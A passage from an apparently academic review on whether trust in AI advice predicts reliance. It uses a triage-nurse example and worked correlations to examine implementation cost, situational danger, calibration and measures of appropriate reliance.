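Some AI advice takes more work to follow than other advice. If the triage AI suggests a 2, the nurse can enter it with one keystroke. If it recommends an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for the man with the aching jaw, she has to find a free machine and spend ten minutes on it. Her trust in the AI might predict whether she does the ECG better than it predicts whether she enters the 2. If so, trust would predict reliance better when advice has a higher implementation cost, meaning that acting on it takes more effort, money or time.

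This is still a hypothesis. Yu's meta-analysis is compatible with it, because the correlation between trust and behaviour varied so much between settings, but doesn't test it. Yu examined four possible moderators (conditions that make a relation stronger or weaker): how a study measured trust; whether the AI was a robot, a virtual agent or embedded software; whether the study was an experiment; and whether it took place online. None of these captures what people gave up to follow the AI. Yu also used them to study what raises trust, not what trust leads to. Most of the possible consequences of trust had only one or two results each, too few to compare groups of studies.

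### Installing a system, making a mistake and doing what it says

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, use "cost" to mean a feature of the AI system, like its capability or transparency, rather than the effort of acting on its advice. They ask how such features affect people's acceptance of AI. One of their examples is investment in infrastructure. A hospital pays to install a triage AI before any nurse uses it, so this cost may explain why one hospital has the AI and another doesn't, but it can't explain why one nurse follows the AI more often than a colleague does.

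Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, use "costs" to mean the harm from following bad advice. Implementation cost, the work of carrying out the advice, can have the opposite effect. Under the earlier decision rule, the AI needs a larger accuracy lead over the nurse when its advice takes more work to carry out, but a smaller lead when mistakes do more harm. An experiment that varies the penalty for mistakes therefore can't show the effect of implementation cost.

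The effort of rejecting the advice also matters. If a nurse has to write a reason every time she disagrees with the AI, following its advice is easier, even if that takes a minute or two.

### How cost could separate people by their trust

If nearly all nurses follow an AI's advice, their behaviour varies too little for trust to predict much. If acting on the advice becomes more costly, some nurses will stop following it, and they will tend to be the ones who trust the AI least. This could strengthen the correlation between trust and reliance even if trust has no more influence on anyone than before.

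To see by how much, suppose each nurse has an underlying inclination to follow the AI, which depends partly on her trust and partly on other things, such as her workload. Trust and inclination are both normally distributed (they follow the familiar bell curve), and the correlation between them is 0.5. A nurse follows the advice if her inclination is above some cut-off, and a higher cost raises the cut-off. A researcher sees only whether she followed the advice. The correlation between trust and following is then

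observed r = 0.5 × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of nurses who follow the advice, z is the cut-off that produces that share, in standard units, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The formula works because the covariance between inclination and following is φ(z). Trust has a correlation of 0.5 with inclination, so its covariance with following is half as large. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, turns this into a correlation.

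When 95% of nurses follow the advice, φ(z) is 0.103 and the standard deviation is 0.218, so the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.103 / 0.218 = 0.24. When 50% follow it, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.40. The table also splits the nurses into a more trusting half and a less trusting half.

| Share who follow the advice | Correlation with trust | Share of the more trusting half | Share of the less trusting half |
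|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 99% | 91% |
| 80% | 0.35 | 91% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 31% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.24 | 9% | 1% |

The correlation between trust and following the advice is highest when half the nurses follow it, and falls again as the advice becomes too costly for most of them. If the AI told nurses to wake a cardiologist at 3 a.m. and only 5% did so, trust would predict their behaviour no better than it predicts whether they press a key. Under this explanation, cost strengthens the link when most people would otherwise follow the advice, and weakens it when most people already don't.

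The effect is also fairly small over much of the range. Going from 80% to 50% raises the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.40, a difference that would be hard to detect in a typical study.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision after talking to an AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted this weakly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. The coefficient comes from a probit model, which estimates effects on an underlying inclination like the one above. It also holds other influences constant, so it isn't quite a correlation, but if we treat it as one, the correlation with the actual decision would be about 0.17. If 95% of participants had changed their decision, it would have been about 0.10. The nearly even split made the link look about as strong as it could, so the share of people who changed their decision doesn't explain why the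 link was weak.

### Following cheap advice by default

Another possibility is that when advice costs little to act on, people follow it without considering how much they trust the AI. Eckhardt and colleagues note that people may use AI as a shortcut to save mental effort. A busy nurse might accept the level on the screen the way people accept the default settings on a new phone.

This would weaken the link more than the split alone does. Suppose 80% of nurses accept the AI's level by default and the other 20% decide as in the model above, with half of them following the AI. In total, 90% follow it. The correlation between trust and following is

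(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.399) / √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.13

If all the nurses had made a decision and 90% had followed the AI, the correlation would have been 0.29. Trust can therefore predict behaviour much better in one case than in the other, even when the same share of people follow the advice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some evidence that people accept readily available answers too easily. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given difficult questions, which they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had asked for its advice or it appeared automatically. They answered more questions than people without the AI but were right only about a third as often.

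However, participants' confidence in their answers nearly doubled. Someone who followed an AI by default, without judging whether it was right, would not necessarily become more confident. It seems more likely that many participants believed the AI, at least for the moment, so their behaviour may have been consistent with their trust.

When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people asked for and followed the AI's advice less. They may have done so simply because following it had become a worse bet, rather than because the cost made them think. The penalty was for wrong answers, not for following the AI, and participants could safely answer "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 100 and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the AI is worth following whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 100, the AI is worth following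 only if it is right more than half the time.

### Stopping to think before paying

People might also think harder about whether the AI is any good when acting on its advice is costly. The nurse can enter a 2 without forming an opinion of the AI, but before she spends ten minutes on an ECG, she may well ask herself how often it has been right about heart problems. Trust would then have more influence on her decision, and the underlying correlation would rise above 0.5. In the split between more and less trusting people, by contrast, only the observed correlation changes.

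Thinking harder might not have this effect, though. The nurse may also consider the man's age, her own examination and the 15 people in the waiting room. These are good reasons for or against an ECG, but they have little to do with her trust in the AI. Thinking harder could therefore make her behaviour more sensible but harder to predict from her trust.

In a study of financial advice by Kapadia and colleagues, the link between trust and intended reliance was slightly stronger among people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge (an interaction of 0.039, p = 0.002). People who are better able to think about advice may act more in line with their trust in it. But this evidence is indirect and the effect is small. Financial knowledge isn't the same as deliberation, and the advice was for characters in fictional scenarios, so following it would have cost the participants nothing.

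### The low-cost hypothesis

Research on environmental behaviour suggests the opposite prediction. *Green and Greenback* (2003) sets out the low-cost hypothesis, proposed by the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer. They argue that environmental concern affects what people do mainly when acting on it takes little money or effort. Concern should therefore be a better predictor of who sorts their rubbish than of who gives up their car. If the same holds for AI, trust should be a better predictor of whether the nurse enters the 2 than of whether she does the ECG.

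One reason may be that high costs often differ a lot between people. Sorting rubbish takes nearly everyone a few minutes, but giving up a car is easy for someone who lives next to a railway station and close to impossible for someone on a farm. The person on the farm may care more about the environment and still drive.

Suppose trust contributes a variance of 1 to the nurses' inclination to follow the AI, and everything else contributes 3. The correlation between trust and inclination is then 1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5, as before. Now suppose an ECG takes ten minutes on a quiet shift and forty on a busy one. If these differences in time are unrelated to trust and add a variance of 4, the underlying correlation falls to 1 / √(1 + 3 + 4) = 0.35. If half the nurses do the ECG, the observed correlation is 0.28, a little above the 0.24 for an entry on the screen that 95% of them accept. If the differences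 add a variance of 9 instead, the observed correlation for the ECG is 0.22, a little below that for the screen entry.

Both predictions can therefore be right, depending on how much the cost varies from person to person. A cost that is about the same for everyone, such as a fixed fee, should tend to strengthen the link between trust and reliance if it brings the share of people who follow the advice closer to half. A cost that is trivial for some people and ruinous for others is more likely to weaken the link. For much of the advice people now ask AI for, such as whether to see a doctor or change jobs, the cost varies enormously, so the low-cost hypothesis may be the better guide.

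Psychologists have also disagreed about how a behaviour's difficulty affects its link with attitudes, and Florian Kaiser and Wesley Schultz tested three rival models in *The Attitude–Behavior Relationship* (2009). Comparing easy and hard behaviours is tricky because the share of people who do each also affects the correlation. If 90% of people sort their rubbish and 10% have given up their cars, our formula gives the same correlation for both, 0.29, when the underlying correlation is 0.5. If trust or concern predicts the easy behaviour better than this and the hard one worse, something other than these shares must be responsible. But if 60% sort their rubbish and 5% have given up their cars, the shares alone produce a weaker correlation for giving up cars, and no theory about attitudes is needed to explain it.

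Yu's finding that trust predicts intention better than behaviour fits the low-cost hypothesis, since stating an intention to follow an AI costs nothing, whereas following it may cost something. This is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and measuring trust and intention in the same questionnaire can inflate the link between them.

### Cheap and costly advice in studies of AI

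If people follow advice by default when doing so is easy, nearly everyone should follow the AI in studies where that takes no effort, and trust should make little difference. The fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues doesn't fit this prediction well. Accepting the AI's verdict was easier than doing more research, yet participants accepted it only a little over half the time, and the correlation between trust and acceptance was higher than the average in either review.

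The even split may be part of the reason. When people are divided nearly in half, the observed correlation is about 80% of the underlying one, the maximum under these assumptions.

People with less trust in the AI made more use of the underlying documents. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The extra effort here went into checking the AI rather than following it, and distrust seems to have made people willing to do it. A study that recorded only who did the extra work, and not what it was for, could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

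The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also faced no cost in following the AI's advice, since they only had to change an answer in a web experiment. Trust and reliance were more weakly linked among them than among the fact-checkers, but we can't attribute the difference to cost. Expertise could matter more, since the dermatologists were experts judging cases in their own field and most of the fact-checkers weren't.

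Experiments less often test advice that is costly to follow, because researchers would have to get people to give something up. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) comes closer than most to testing it. Participants decided how to donate real money after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AI also gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often. But donations didn't differ between the groups.

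The low-cost hypothesis would explain this, since trust in an adviser may not be enough to make people part with money. But human advice made no difference either, so perhaps people had already decided how much to give, whoever advised them. The averages could also be equal because the advice led some people to give more and others to give less. And comparing groups doesn't show whether, among people who talked to the AI, those who trusted it most were the most likely to follow its advice.

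A larger experiment shows that advice from an AI can change what people do even when following it means going without things. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They told one group the actual rate of past inflation, let a second talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, did both with a third, and did neither with a fourth. The AI generally recommended cutting back on spending. The conversations changed how much people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending.

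Gorodnichenko and Heil suspect that households often fail to act on what they expect because they don't know what to do about it. If they are right, the AI makes the decision easier even when it recommends something unpleasant. Working out whether to pay down a mortgage or delay buying a car takes effort, and a five-minute conversation with the AI may save more effort than following its advice requires. The total burden of acting on advice would have to include both the effort of deciding and the demands of the advice itself. But their experiment was designed to study the effect of advice, so it doesn't show whether trust mattered more for people who had more to give up.

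### An experiment that varies only the cost

None of these experiments changed the cost of following the AI while keeping everything else the same. Kapadia and colleagues tested whether the stakes of a financial decision changed what people's trust in advice depended on, and found no clear evidence that they did (p = 0.104). Their test was about where trust comes from, and stakes aren't the same as the cost of acting. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, an experiment that researchers at Clemson University registered for August to October 2026, has people count objects in pictures with and without an AI's recommendation. It varies the penalty for wrong answers, so it also addresses the cost of a mistake rather than the cost of following the advice.

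A direct test would give everyone the same AI, the same record of its accuracy and the same rewards for right and wrong answers. Participants would rate their trust, answer a question and see the AI's advice. The experimenter would then randomly assign how much work participants must do to switch to the AI's answer, which could be none, a little or a lot, such as copying out a long string of digits. Keeping their own answer would never take any work. The experimenter should measure trust before people learn how much work switching takes, because they might take a lot of required work as a sign that the advice is good.

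The experimenter could then undo the effect of the split by dividing each observed correlation by φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 95% of people switch when it takes no effort, with a correlation of 0.24 between trust and switching, and 50% switch when it takes some effort. A correlation of 0.40 in the second group would mean an underlying correlation of about 0.5 in both, so the split would explain the whole difference between 0.24 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.56 would mean an underlying correlation of 0.70, and we could conclude that the added effort had made people act more on their trust. A correlation of 0.25 would mean an underlying correlation of only 0.31, which would support the low-cost hypothesis.

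Two more groups would help to explain the result. The first could switch for free but would have to wait 30 seconds before deciding. If trust predicted switching better in this group than among people who could switch for free immediately, time to think would be enough to strengthen the link. In the second group, each person would face a randomly chosen price, with the average equal to the moderate price. If the low-cost hypothesis is right because costs differ between people, trust should predict switching less well in this group than in the group where everyone pays the moderate price.

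With one decision per person, the experiment would need roughly 480 people at each level of cost to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.24 from one of 0.40. The largest samples in Patton's review had only 360 people. Asking each person to make several decisions would reduce the noise, so fewer people would be needed, but the experimenter would have to watch for participants whose growing dislike of the digits outweighs their trust in the AI.

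## Why can trust matter less when the situation seems dangerous?

When a patient looks as if he is dying, nurses may respond the same way whether or not they trust the triage AI. Almost all of them will accept its suggestion of a 1 (most urgent), and almost none will accept a 4 (less urgent). We can then predict little about their behaviour from their trust.

It seems odd that trust could matter less when a situation seems dangerous, because researchers often say that trust matters only where there is risk. In 2022, Stuck, Tomlinson and Bruce Walker reviewed the main theories of trust between people and trust in automation. They concluded that people need trust only when there is a risk, or when they think there is one. If nothing can go wrong, a nurse who distrusts the AI loses nothing by following it, so her distrust may never affect what she does. But trust could make no difference when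 there is no risk, matter a lot when there is some, and matter less again when there is a great deal, rather than predicting reliance steadily better as the danger grows.

### Risk from the situation and risk from the system

Stuck and Tomlinson distinguish two kinds of perceived risk. Perceived situational risk is how dangerous the situation seems to a person, regardless of the system they use. Perceived relational risk is how dangerous it seems to rely on that particular system. A patient with chest pain raises the perceived situational risk even if the AI is excellent. If staff learn that the AI has been missing heart attacks, the perceived relational risk rises, even when their current patients have only twisted ankles.

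In the few studies that Stuck and Tomlinson found, situational risk affected how people behaved towards automation, and relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust. The second result is unsurprising, since thinking a system is dangerous to rely on is close to distrusting it. An experiment that makes the system less reliable therefore changes trust itself. To test whether danger weakens the link between trust and reliance, researchers have to vary the situation and keep the system the same.

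Across 18 studies with 10,779 participants, Yu's meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.03 between "task risk" and trust in AI (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.13). On average, people trusted AI about as much in risky tasks as in safe ones, but this doesn't show whether their trust predicted their behaviour equally well in both. Yu's category also mixes the two kinds of risk, since it includes the amount at stake, which belongs to the situation, and privacy risk, which depends partly on the system.

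### Experiments that compared average levels

Most experiments on danger have compared average trust or average reliance in safer and riskier conditions. In 2010, Perkins and colleagues had people plan routes with an automated aid and varied the danger with a story about driving hazards. People relied on the aid less when the danger was high.

Lyons and Stokes (2012) seemed to find the opposite in a military navigation task. When the risk of attack was high, people favoured an automated tool over a human adviser. However, the adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk condition his route always contradicted the record of past attacks, so people had good reason to ignore him whatever they thought of automation.

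A virtual-reality experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin used a more vivid danger. Sixty-five people played operators on another planet who had to walk along a ramp to restart a transmitter. The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before stepping onto it, they had to diagnose the atmosphere and, if necessary, coat the ramp with the right alloy. If they got this wrong, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't hurry back fell for a second and a half before the scene turned white.

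For 34 of the participants, an aid named the exact condition and the alloy to use. It was always right, but they didn't know that, and the researchers asked them to check it. The other 31 had an aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to take readings anyway. People with the fuller aid checked less than the others, by 0.94 standard deviations at a height of half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. The gap shrank because people with the fuller aid checked more at 70 metres. Average trust was about the same at both heights, so something other than a change in trust must have made them more careful.

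This doesn't show that trust predicted checking less well at 70 metres. If everyone had checked 10 percentage points more often at that height, average reliance would have fallen, but the correlation between trust and checking would have stayed the same.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust in a simulated self-driving car and reliance on it both fell when conditions worsened. The 40 participants could watch YouTube while the car drove itself. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. The average number of times participants took over the controls rose from 1.32 to 3.32, and the share of time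 they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

The swerves make these results hard to interpret. Unlike rain, a swerve is evidence about the quality of the car's software, so the second drive raised relational risk as well as situational risk. Everyone also did the sunny drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their findings, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effects of the rain from those of the swerves. Because they compared the averages for each drive, their results don't show whether trust predicted takeovers better in one drive than in the other.

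*On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022) reports that drivers were comfortable using lane-centring and speed control on curvy motorways and congested highways, but used them less in unstable traffic and on roundabouts. Yet their trust in the automation didn't vary with the driving conditions. Although this is again a comparison of averages, it fits the idea that drivers respond to the situation directly, without first changing their minds about the system.

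### Experiments that tested the link

Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behaviour*, varied internal and external risk separately and tested whether either one changed the effects of trust. Thirty-seven people drove a simulated car. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe the task in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, which appears to be an early report of the same experiment. The car drove itself but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so a voice told the driver when to take over. In some drives the warnings were always right, and in others 30% were false alarms. Fog cut the distance that drivers could see from about 1,000 feet to 500, which left them 7 seconds to react instead of 14. During the drives, they also searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen.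 They earned a point for each Q and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop.

Unreliable warnings lowered trust, but fog did not, which makes it more likely that the swerves caused much of the drop in trust in Ebinger and colleagues' second drive. The reliability of the warnings (relational risk) also changed how strongly trust affected performance on the letter task, but visibility (situational risk) did not. Performance on this task is an indirect measure, because drivers may find fewer Qs either because they keep looking up at the road or because they are slow at finding letters.

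Chancey and Handley's 2017 paper on compliance and reliance also reports an experiment on risk. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly. Trust accounted for part of the effect that the automation's errors had on compliance among participants who faced a longer session, but not among the rest. Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), who didn't vary the risk, also found no sign that errors affected compliance through trust.

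These results suggest that trust starts to influence behaviour once people have something to lose. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ. Suppose the effect through trust is 0.20 in one group and 0.10 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.09. Only the larger effect is significant, but the difference between them, 0.10 with a standard error of 0.13, could easily be chance. Wiczorek and Manzey also paid people according to their performance, so their participants did have something to lose.

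Chua, Pal and Banerjee (2023), in *AI-enabled investment advice*, asked 368 people who had invested in shares to imagine adding to their portfolio. A fictional system, SMART-AI-TRADER, advised half to buy a blue-chip stock (a share in a large, stable company) and the other half to buy a penny stock, whose price can swing wildly. Participants said how far they intended to follow the advice, then rated their trust in such systems, the systems' accuracy and their own attitude to using them.

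With attitude and perceived accuracy held constant, the coefficient between trust and intention was −0.05 for the blue-chip stock and 0.21 for the penny stock. Chua and colleagues give a t value of −20.54 for the difference, which would put it beyond doubt. But their standard errors are 0.16 and 0.10, and these imply a far smaller value:

0.26 / √(0.16² + 0.10²) = 0.26 / 0.19 ≈ 1.4

A difference this large would turn up about one time in six even if risk had no effect. The published figure is roughly what you get if you mistake the standard errors for standard deviations and so divide by the square root of the sample size twice.

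There is probably still something in these data, because trust overlaps so much with attitude and perceived accuracy that its separate coefficient is hard to estimate. Together with age, gender and confidence about investing, the three ratings accounted for 12% of the variance in intention in the blue-chip group and 62% in the penny-stock group. We can also work back from the coefficients to the plain correlation between trust and intention. If we ignore the background variables and assume that trust and perceived accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 in both groups, it is

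blue-chip: −0.05 + 0.45 × 0.68 − 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.14

penny stock: 0.21 + 0.39 × 0.75 + 0.19 × 0.7 = 0.64

The second term is the coefficient for attitude times attitude's correlation with trust, and the third is the same product for perceived accuracy. By this estimate, trust correlated much more strongly with intention when the investment was risky.

It is less clear that the risk was responsible. Chua and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, but the blue-chip group was five years older on average, and all 23 participants whose highest qualifications were O or A levels were in the penny-stock group. Chance would very rarely produce gaps like these. The participants also only said what they intended to do, with no money at stake. And an investor, unlike the nurse, can avoid the danger by not buying anything.

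Kapadia and colleagues' null result for financial stakes doesn't bear on the link, since it was about where trust comes from.

### When nearly everyone makes the same choice

Chancey and Handley's results and those of Chua and colleagues suggest that, if anything, risk makes trust matter more. But the risks in these studies were a longer stay in a laboratory and a loss on an imaginary investment. Trust could matter less in a real emergency, partly for an arithmetical reason.

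Assume, as we did for costly advice, that trust has a correlation of 0.5 with nurses' underlying inclination to follow the AI. If half of them follow it, the observed correlation is 0.40. Now the AI suggests a 4 for a man with crushing chest pain, and only 2% of nurses enter it. The observed correlation is

0.5 × 0.048 / √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.17

Trust has as much influence as before. The more trusting half of the nurses are about eleven times as likely to follow the AI as the less trusting half (3.7% against 0.3%). But the correlation between trust and following the AI is very small, because so few nurses in either half follow it.

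Danger can also make nearly everyone accept the AI's advice. If the AI suggests a 1 for the same man and 98% of nurses enter it, the correlation is again 0.17.

A study that combined both kinds of advice could miss the effect of danger. Suppose half of the AI's suggestions are level 1 and half are level 4. Nurses follow half of each when patients seem stable, but 98% of the 1s and 2% of the 4s when patients seem to be in danger. Overall reliance is 50% in both situations, so danger appears to have no effect. But the correlation between trust and reliance drops from 0.40 to 0.05 when patients seem to be in danger, because whether nurses follow the advice then depends almost entirely on which level the AI suggests.

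### Blame, rules and fear

Danger may also bring in influences that compete with trust, such as blame. If a nurse expects an extra loss, A, only for mistakes she makes by following the AI, the earlier decision rule tells her to follow it when

(T − S) × (B + L) − (1 − T) × A > c

With the earlier values (B and L at 100, c at 20 and S at 0.7), T, the AI's chance of being right as she sees it, had to be above 0.80. With A at 300, the rule becomes

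200T − 140 − 300 + 300T > 20

which simplifies to 500T > 460, so the AI's chance has to be above 0.92.

Greater harm to the patient doesn't have this effect by itself. If the loss from a wrong answer rises from 100 to 900 and A stays at 300, the threshold falls to 0.78, because the nurse's own mistakes have become more harmful too. It returns to 0.92 only if the blame also rises ninefold, to 2,700. Danger should therefore make people less willing to follow an AI when it widens the gap between the blame for trusting the AI and the blame for trusting themselves.

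If every nurse faced the same blame, it would have its effect by changing the share who follow the AI, as in the chest-pain example. When blame varies between nurses, it weakens the influence of trust itself, as uneven costs do. A nurse who rates the AI at 0.90 but has a strict manager would reject its advice, while a colleague who rates it at 0.82 but has a lenient manager would accept it.

Trust can matter less when rules prevent nurses from deciding for themselves whether to follow the AI. Suppose a hospital forbids nurses to accept the AI's level in half of all dangerous cases, and they accept it half the time in the rest. They then accept it in 25% of dangerous cases, and the correlation between trust and acceptance is 0.23. If they were free to decide every time and still accepted it in 25% of cases, the correlation would be 0.37.

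Fear may change how much people trust a system as well as influence their decisions directly. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) examines whether emotions such as anxiety connect perceived risk with trust in automated cars. Trust still predicts what a frightened driver does if she takes the wheel because fear has made her trust the car less, but not if she grabs it without thinking about how good the car is.

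A perfectly calm person might also have checked more at 70 metres, so the extra checking doesn't show that fear acted directly, even though average trust didn't change. Suppose she thinks the aid is 95% likely to be right, and checking it means a loss of 10. If a mistake means a loss of 100, her expected loss from not checking is 5, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a mistake means a loss of 900, the expected loss rises to 45, and checking becomes worthwhile.

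### Cost and danger can have opposite effects

Cost and danger can both discourage people from following an AI's advice, yet they may have opposite effects on the link between trust and reliance. Cost strengthens the link if it lowers the share of nurses who follow the advice from nearly all to about half, while danger weakens it if it lowers that share from half to almost none.

Danger could instead strengthen the link between trust and reliance if nearly all the nurses had been accepting the advice and the danger led half of them to reject it. In Chua and colleagues' study, the average intention to follow the advice was 3.84 out of 7 for the penny stock, compared with 4.85 for the blue-chip stock. The penny stock therefore didn't discourage nearly everyone, and there was still plenty of room for trust to make a difference.

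Cost and danger may still tend to differ in practice. Hospitals are more likely to have rules about chest pain than about advice that takes ten minutes to carry out, and they don't hold inquiries over unnecessary ECGs. But this is a guess, and none of the experiments tested it.

### Simulated danger

Researchers can't ethically put people in serious danger, so they use frightening stories, small payments, longer sessions and virtual heights. These methods can show what happens when risk rises from almost nothing to mildly unpleasant, but they are much less informative about situations in which nearly everyone refuses to rely on the AI.

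The virtual ramp came closer to real danger than most experiments do, but participants knew they could take off the headset. The results also lacked the people who might have reacted most strongly, because the researchers excluded one person with a clinical fear of heights and another gave up after seeing the 70-metre drop. The researchers left out three more people who never checked the aid. The remaining participants found the high ramp less risky by the end than at the start. Experienced nurses may similarly get used to seeing patients with chest pain, and could then perceive less situational risk than a student reading about an imaginary patient.

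In Yu's figures, the correlation between task risk and trust averaged 0.02 in 14 online studies and 0.59 in three in-person studies. The in-person studies had only 220 participants between them, so the 0.59 could easily be far too high, but the relationship may still differ between online and in-person settings.

Hospitals could study real danger without adding to it, because triage systems already record which of the AI's urgency levels nurses accept. If the nurses also rated their trust in the AI each month, and how dangerous a sample of cases had seemed, researchers could compare how strongly trust correlates with acceptance in frightening and routine cases. They would need to analyse advice to treat a patient sooner separately from advice to let a patient wait, and to correct each correlation for the share of nurses who accepted the advice. If the correlation were still weaker in the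 frightening cases, differences in acceptance rates couldn't fully explain it, and it would be worth asking the nurses about blame, rules and fear.

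## When is trust calibrated, and does calibrated trust lead to correct reliance?

When people rely on an AI as much as they trust it, misplaced trust can do harm. A nurse who trusts a poor triage AI and always acts on that trust will repeat its mistakes. Many researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. This prevents some mistakes, but a nurse can judge an AI's overall quality correctly and still follow its advice for patients it has assessed wrongly.

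### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches what a system can do. Calibration is poor when trust is too high (overtrust) or too low (distrust).

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. Suppose a nurse worked with three triage AIs that were right for 60%, 75% and 90% of patients, and she expected them to be right for 74%, 75% and 76%. Her expectations were correct on average, but her resolution was poor, because a 30-point difference in capability changed her trust by only 2 points. A colleague who expected 40%, 55% and 70% had excellent resolution but poor calibration, because she underestimated each AI by 20 points.

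Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a nurse trusts different parts of a system to different degrees. If the AI is right for 95% of injuries and 65% of chest pains, and she sees equal numbers of each, an overall expectation of 80% matches its average accuracy but is too low for injuries and too high for chest pains. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes in the AI's capability from moment to moment. For example, if blood results arrive late one night, she would trust the AI less that night, rather than only after months of such nights.

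These examples treat trust as expected accuracy, which we can compare with the AI's actual accuracy. We can't make this comparison with scores from trust questionnaires. If a nurse scores 5 out of 7 for trust and the AI is right for 80% of patients, we can't tell whether her trust is too high. Researchers can ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy, as Biswas and colleagues did, but such estimates are narrower than trust. Researchers can also check whether trust rises when the AI improves, but this mainly tests resolution.

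People may also have accurate beliefs about a system without acting on them. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped to calibrate people's confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

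Lee and See think that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity together can reduce both overreliance and underreliance. This is plausible, but the reduction depends heavily on specificity. If a nurse's trust were so specific that it changed correctly from one patient to the next, she would nearly know which of the AI's suggestions were right. Knowing how good the AI is overall is much easier but would help her much less.

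### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of how well people choose when to follow an AI. Like the switch rate after disagreement, both compare people's answers before and after the advice, and leave out cases in which the first answer already matched it. The measures are:

- relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice;
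- relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which a person who was right resists wrong advice.

Correct switching (changing to the AI's answer when it is right) doesn't mean much without correct resistance (keeping your own answer when the AI is wrong), and vice versa. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for correct switching and 0% for correct resistance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements should score about 30% for correct switching and 70% for correct resistance. The two scores add up to about 100% whenever switching is unrelated to whether the AI is right, so a total well above 100% suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad.

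### One hundred patients

Suppose a nurse and an AI each decide whether 100 patients need to see a doctor immediately. Every answer is yes or no, and the results are:

- both are right for 55 patients;
- only the nurse is right for 15;
- only the AI is right for 25;
- both are wrong for 5.

The nurse is right for 70 patients and the AI for 80. With only two possible answers, they agree when they are both wrong, so they agree about 60 patients and disagree about 40. If the nurse keeps her answer whenever they agree, then

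right answers = 55 + 25 × correct switching + 15 × correct resistance

| What the nurse does when they disagree | Share of disagreements in which she follows the AI | Correct switching | Correct resistance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Follows it at random | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | about 76 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
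| Chooses case by case | 62.5% | 80% | 67% | 85 |

The AI is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5%. If a nurse knows this and follows the AI in a random 62.5% of them, she gets 55 + 25 × 0.625 + 15 × 0.375 = 76.25 right. Her reliance matches the AI's accuracy in disagreements, but she would do better to follow it every time. If she instead matched its overall accuracy by following it in 80% of disagreements, she would get 78 right.

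The nurse in the last row also follows the AI in 25 disagreements, but she switches in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right and keeps her own answer in 10 of the 15 where it is wrong. She gets 85 right, more than she or the AI would alone. A matched level of trust therefore doesn't ensure correct reliance, because two people can rely on an AI equally often and get quite different results.

Schemmer and colleagues note that when nobody can detect the AI's mistakes, the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never follow it if it is worse. The nurse then needs to know only that the AI is more accurate than she is. She would make the same decisions whether she thought it was right for 80% of patients or 95%, so precise calibration would not improve them. When the AI's mistakes are detectable, precise calibration would not show her which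 recommendations to reject.

### How often people follow advice, and when

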